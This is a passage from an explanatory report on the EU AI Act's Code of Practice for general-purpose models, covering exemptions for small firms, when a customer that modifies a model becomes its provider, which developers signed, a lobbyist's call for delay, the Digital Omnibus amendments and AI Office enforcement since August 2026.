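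The case for proportionate measures rests on Recital 109 of the AI Act, which calls for simplified ways for SMEs to comply, without excessive cost, though "without prejudice to Union copyright law". A start-up with fifteen staff can obey the same copying rules as Google, but keeping the same records and running the same complaints system would take a much larger share of its budget. In its comments on the second draft, ACT, the app developers' association, similarly asked for transparency duties to match what SMEs could manage in practice.

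Most of the exemptions fitted this reasoning. For example, SMEs did not have to document which piracy sites they had excluded, but they still had to exclude them. The exemption from handling complaints is harder to defend, because an author whose work a start-up has copied needs an answer as much as one whose work Google has copied.

The final chapter comes closer to the rightsholders' position. It keeps a general statement that commitments requiring proportionate measures should reflect a provider's size, but the word "proportionate" appears only in the measure on infringing outputs. A small provider therefore has a clear basis for lighter treatment on only one of the five measures.

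### When a customer becomes a provider

On 18 July, eight days after the Code appeared, the European Commission published guidelines on when a firm that modifies a model takes on provider duties. A firm becomes the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

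Suppose the Bologna company fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

- **Original training:** 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 operations.
- **One-third threshold:** 2.4 × 10^23 operations.
- **Fine-tuning:** 50,000 job applications of 1,000 tokens each, used three times, make 150 million tokens. 6 × 8 billion × 150 million = 7.2 × 10^18 operations.

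The company is about 33,000 times below the threshold and would need about 1.7 billion applications of the same length to reach it.

The company may not know how much computing power the original training took, because that figure on the form is only for authorities. If the company can't estimate it, it uses a third of the Commission's general threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations for an ordinary model (a third of 10^23) and 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk (a third of 10^25). In the example, the substitute threshold is about seven times lower than the real one, but the company is still more than 4,000 times below it.

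A firm whose modification did make it a model provider would have to document only that modification, and its copyright policy and training summary would cover only the data it added. If the original model posed systemic risk, the firm would also take on the much heavier duties for such models. The Commission expects few modifications to have this effect at present but thinks the number may grow as firms use more computing power. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law. Even so, ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to make a small firm a model provider.

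### How the text compares with the Alliance's demands

Neither Toffaletti nor the Alliance is known to have publicly assessed these two chapters, so this comparison rests on the texts alone. In 2022 the Alliance wanted providers to make their models conform to European requirements as far as possible before selling access. The Transparency chapter only requires them to describe their models, so a provider can complete the form accurately even if its model is poorly suited to recruitment.

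The chapter comes closest to the Alliance's position in its rules on technical documentation. Downstream firms get a standard set of facts, and the 14-day limit makes them less dependent on a supplier's good faith. The chapter matches the Alliance's other points less closely. Downstream firms learn the broad sources of the training data but not its coverage, and the form gives them no measure of accuracy or robustness. The chapter's quality controls apply to the provider's records rather than to how the provider developed the model.

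In December 2023 the European DIGITAL SME Alliance also wanted independent bodies to assess very large models. Under the Transparency chapter, however, providers fill in their own forms, and no outside body has to check the answers before a customer relies on them. The Alliance wanted lighter rules for smaller developers too, which the two chapters reflect mainly in the copyright chapter's statement on proportionality. Neither chapter addresses its 2023 complaint about suppliers that disclaim liability. If the Bologna tool discriminates or copies a protected test, the company's claim against its supplier still depends on their contract and the general law.

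## Which large providers signed, and what has Toffaletti argued since?

Most of the largest US and European developers of general-purpose models have signed the whole Code, but Meta refused. Neither Toffaletti nor the Alliance is known to have commented publicly on the final Code or on who signed it. Toffaletti's only known intervention on the AI Act since then is an October 2025 op-ed about small companies' duties under the Act's high-risk rules, and it does not discuss the Code.

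### The signatories

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the full Code. The largest are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the best-known European developers are Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The other twelve are AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Almawave, Domyn and Fastweb are Italian, so the Bologna company could find a domestic supplier that has accepted every chapter.

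The Commission lists xAI separately because the company signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories.

In April 2026, the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. By 1 August, the day before enforcement began, eight had left the list (Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing) and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission gave no reason for the departures. None of the eight is a major model developer, and an organisation that puts no general-purpose model on the market has no provider duties to show compliance with.

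The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. It lets them meet regularly with their regulator.

More than 180 organisations have signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Signing that code does not affect what a model provider tells its customers.

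### Meta's refusal and Google's reservations

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty for model developers and went far beyond the AI Act, as Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He also said it would "stunt European companies looking to build businesses on top of" the most advanced models. Kaplan presented this as a concern European businesses had raised, and some European chief executives had asked for more time to comply.

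The European DIGITAL SME Alliance had argued the opposite in 2022, that weak duties on large providers shift compliance costs onto the small firms that use their models.

Meta was concerned about access to models, because a provider that faces more work in Europe may release a model there late or not at all. The Alliance was concerned about what a small firm must find out and prove once it has a model. Both problems can be real, and strict rules for providers could reduce the second while making the first worse.

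For a firm like the Bologna company, the Alliance's argument is stronger than Meta's. If one model arrives late, the company can use another, but only a model's developer can tell it how that model was trained. Meta must also meet the basic duties in Article 53 whether or not it signs, so its objection applies only to what the Code adds. Its main US competitors accepted those additions, which suggests that large developers can work with the Code, though releases in Europe could still be slower.

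Google signed with reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company said the final text came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than earlier versions. It still warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could hold back the development and use of AI in Europe. It did not say which passages of the Code it meant.

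The point about trade secrets matters most to downstream firms, because the Transparency chapter lets providers withhold confidential information. Because Google signed, these firms are guaranteed a reply when they request information, but the reply may be incomplete.

### What a signature changes for a customer

If the Bologna company buys from a full signatory, it can cite the supplier's public commitment to the 14-day limit. If it buys from Meta, or from xAI, which signed only the part on systemic risk, it has the same legal right to information, but the supplier has not promised a deadline.

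According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), providers that sign the Code signal that they intend to adhere to it. This is weaker than a contract, and the Bologna company is not a party to the Code. If it wants a deadline it can enforce itself, it should ask for one in its supply agreement.

A downstream provider can also complain to the AI Office about any model provider, whether or not it has signed the code. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened this route on 31 July 2026. The company must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, give reasons for the complaint and supply enough information for the Commission to assess it. It can write in any official EU language. The Commission treats complaints confidentially but doesn't accept anonymous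 ones, and its instructions set no time limit for a decision.

The channel covers breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, and missing a deadline in the Code is not automatically a breach of them. If a signatory took 20 days to answer, the Bologna company would have to argue that the delay broke the signatory's legal duty to inform it. The missed deadline would help its case, since the signatory had accepted 14 days as a normal limit. The hotel chain could not use this channel because it built no AI system.

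### Toffaletti's call for a delay

When Toffaletti's op-ed appeared on 23 October 2025, the duties for sellers of high-risk AI systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. He supported the Act's aims but argued that the EU had not finished the tools companies needed to comply.

He gave figures for three of them:

- **Standards.** The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had published 15 of the 45 technical standards needed, and the Commission had published none. Even on optimistic projections, nearly half would miss the August deadline.
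- **Sandboxes.** By May 2025 only Spain had a sandbox ready, and it was not yet fully tested. Denmark, France and Luxembourg planned to adapt existing ones, while ten member states had not even proposed the necessary legislation.
- **National authorities.** Only eight of the 27 member states had clearly designated the authorities that would supervise companies and advise them.

An EU project to support the sandboxes was due to deliver its final guidance in July 2026, a month before the deadline. Toffaletti wrote that small firms would have to either guess what compliance required and risk expensive rework, or delay their products. Large model providers had compliance teams that could handle the uncertainty.

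He proposed that high-risk duties bind SMEs no earlier than six months after all the relevant standards, sandboxes and guidance were in operation. Companies would use that time to study the standards, test their systems and make changes. He did not ask to delay model providers' duties, which had already begun.

The Alliance had published a report on the same gaps a day earlier, according to MLex's *AI Act’s enforcement is behind schedule, European Digital SME Alliance says* (2025). In a joint letter to the Commission, the Alliance and its co-signatories went further than the op-ed by asking for a delay until August 2027 at the earliest for all companies, with particular consideration for SMEs.

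The argument about standards is the strongest part of the case. Without a harmonised standard, a company has to work out for itself what "accuracy" or "robustness" requires. A twelve-person firm may need outside lawyers and engineers for that, and could still get it wrong. The joint letter's claim that standards are the "only clear path" for SMEs is overstated, since companies may prove compliance in other ways, though these usually cost more.

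### The case against delay

Delay harms the people the rules protect. If the Bologna tool gives lower scores to applicants with foreign-sounding names, they are harmed just as much whether the seller has twelve employees or twelve thousand. Anti-discrimination law still applies, but an applicant usually has to suspect unfair treatment and find evidence of it. The AI Act's high-risk rules require the seller to look for such problems before the tool goes on sale.

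Toffaletti's proposal also had no end date. Because it required all the relevant tools to be ready, one late standard could have postponed the duties for every small firm in the EU. Companies help write the standards, so those that wanted to avoid the rules would have had a reason to work slowly. Governments that were late with their sandboxes would have felt less pressure to finish them. Even well-prepared firms could not have planned their spending around an unknown date.

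Exempting only SMEs might have hurt some of them commercially. For example, a hotel chain choosing between two recruitment tools might prefer the one whose seller already had to meet the requirements.

These objections are weaker against a postponement to a fixed date, which gives companies time without leaving the start date uncertain. But it still makes applicants wait longer for protection.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

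The European Commission proposed to amend the Act in November 2025, less than a month after the op-ed. It acknowledged many of the problems Toffaletti had described, including late national authorities and missing standards. The Commission had also consulted a panel of SMEs, among others, so the op-ed was one of many sources of pressure, and nothing on record shows that the op-ed caused the proposal.

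The Commission first wanted the high-risk duties to start only when the supporting tools were ready, which was close to Toffaletti's idea. Lawmakers replaced this link with fixed dates in their May 2026 compromise, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

| | Toffaletti's op-ed | The Alliance's joint letter | The final law |
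|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets more time | SMEs | All companies | All companies |
| When high-risk duties begin | Six months after the tools are ready | August 2027 at the earliest, and at least six months after the tools are ready | 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| Does the date depend on readiness? | Yes | Yes | No |

The new date for recruitment tools is four months later than the minimum in the joint letter, but that date will apply even if the standards are still missing. Lawmakers also gave member states until 2 August 2027 to set up their sandboxes (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). If Italy opened its sandbox on that day, the Bologna company would have four months to use it before the company's duties began, two fewer than Toffaletti wanted.

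National authorities were also still behind schedule. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact for supervision, a step due the previous August. 高 (2026) cites this figure from European Parliament research in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Toffaletti's count of eight authorities measures something slightly different, but it also points to slow progress.

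The law extends many of the reliefs for SMEs to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff, three times the SME limit, and limited turnover or assets (Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*). ACT, the app developers' group, welcomed the law for addressing several of its members' concerns but still saw gaps (*What European Startups and SMEs Should Know*, 2026).

In *Digital Omnibus*, its response to the original proposal, the Alliance welcomed the delay and a planned EU-level sandbox as "small but meaningful steps". It argued that simpler rules would not end Europe's dependence on imported digital services, which it put at more than 80%, and called for public bodies to favour European suppliers. The statement quotes the Alliance's president, Oliver Grün, rather than Toffaletti. No later public statement by Toffaletti on the AI Act is known.

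### Enforcement since August 2026

The Omnibus left model providers' duties in place, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them through the AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, test models and order changes. In serious cases it can restrict a model in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

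The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, wrote that the Office now expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. In practice, then, the Code is also a standard for companies that refused to sign it.

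Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 providers received a request. The Commission's list had 22 names, including xAI, so at least nine recipients were not on it. The questions covered safety and security, as well as copyright and transparency, which are the two subjects most relevant to downstream firms. A provider can be fined just for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers. The requests went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office, and the Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one.

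Public attention has mostly been on safety. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said providers should "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. The requests for information are the only known formal use of the new powers so far.

Cornelißen notes that enforcement creates no new duties for firms that use a model through an API, but advises them to plan for a model becoming unavailable in the EU. Software developers can make switching models technically easy, but the Bologna company would still have to retest its tool, because a different model might rank the same applicants differently.
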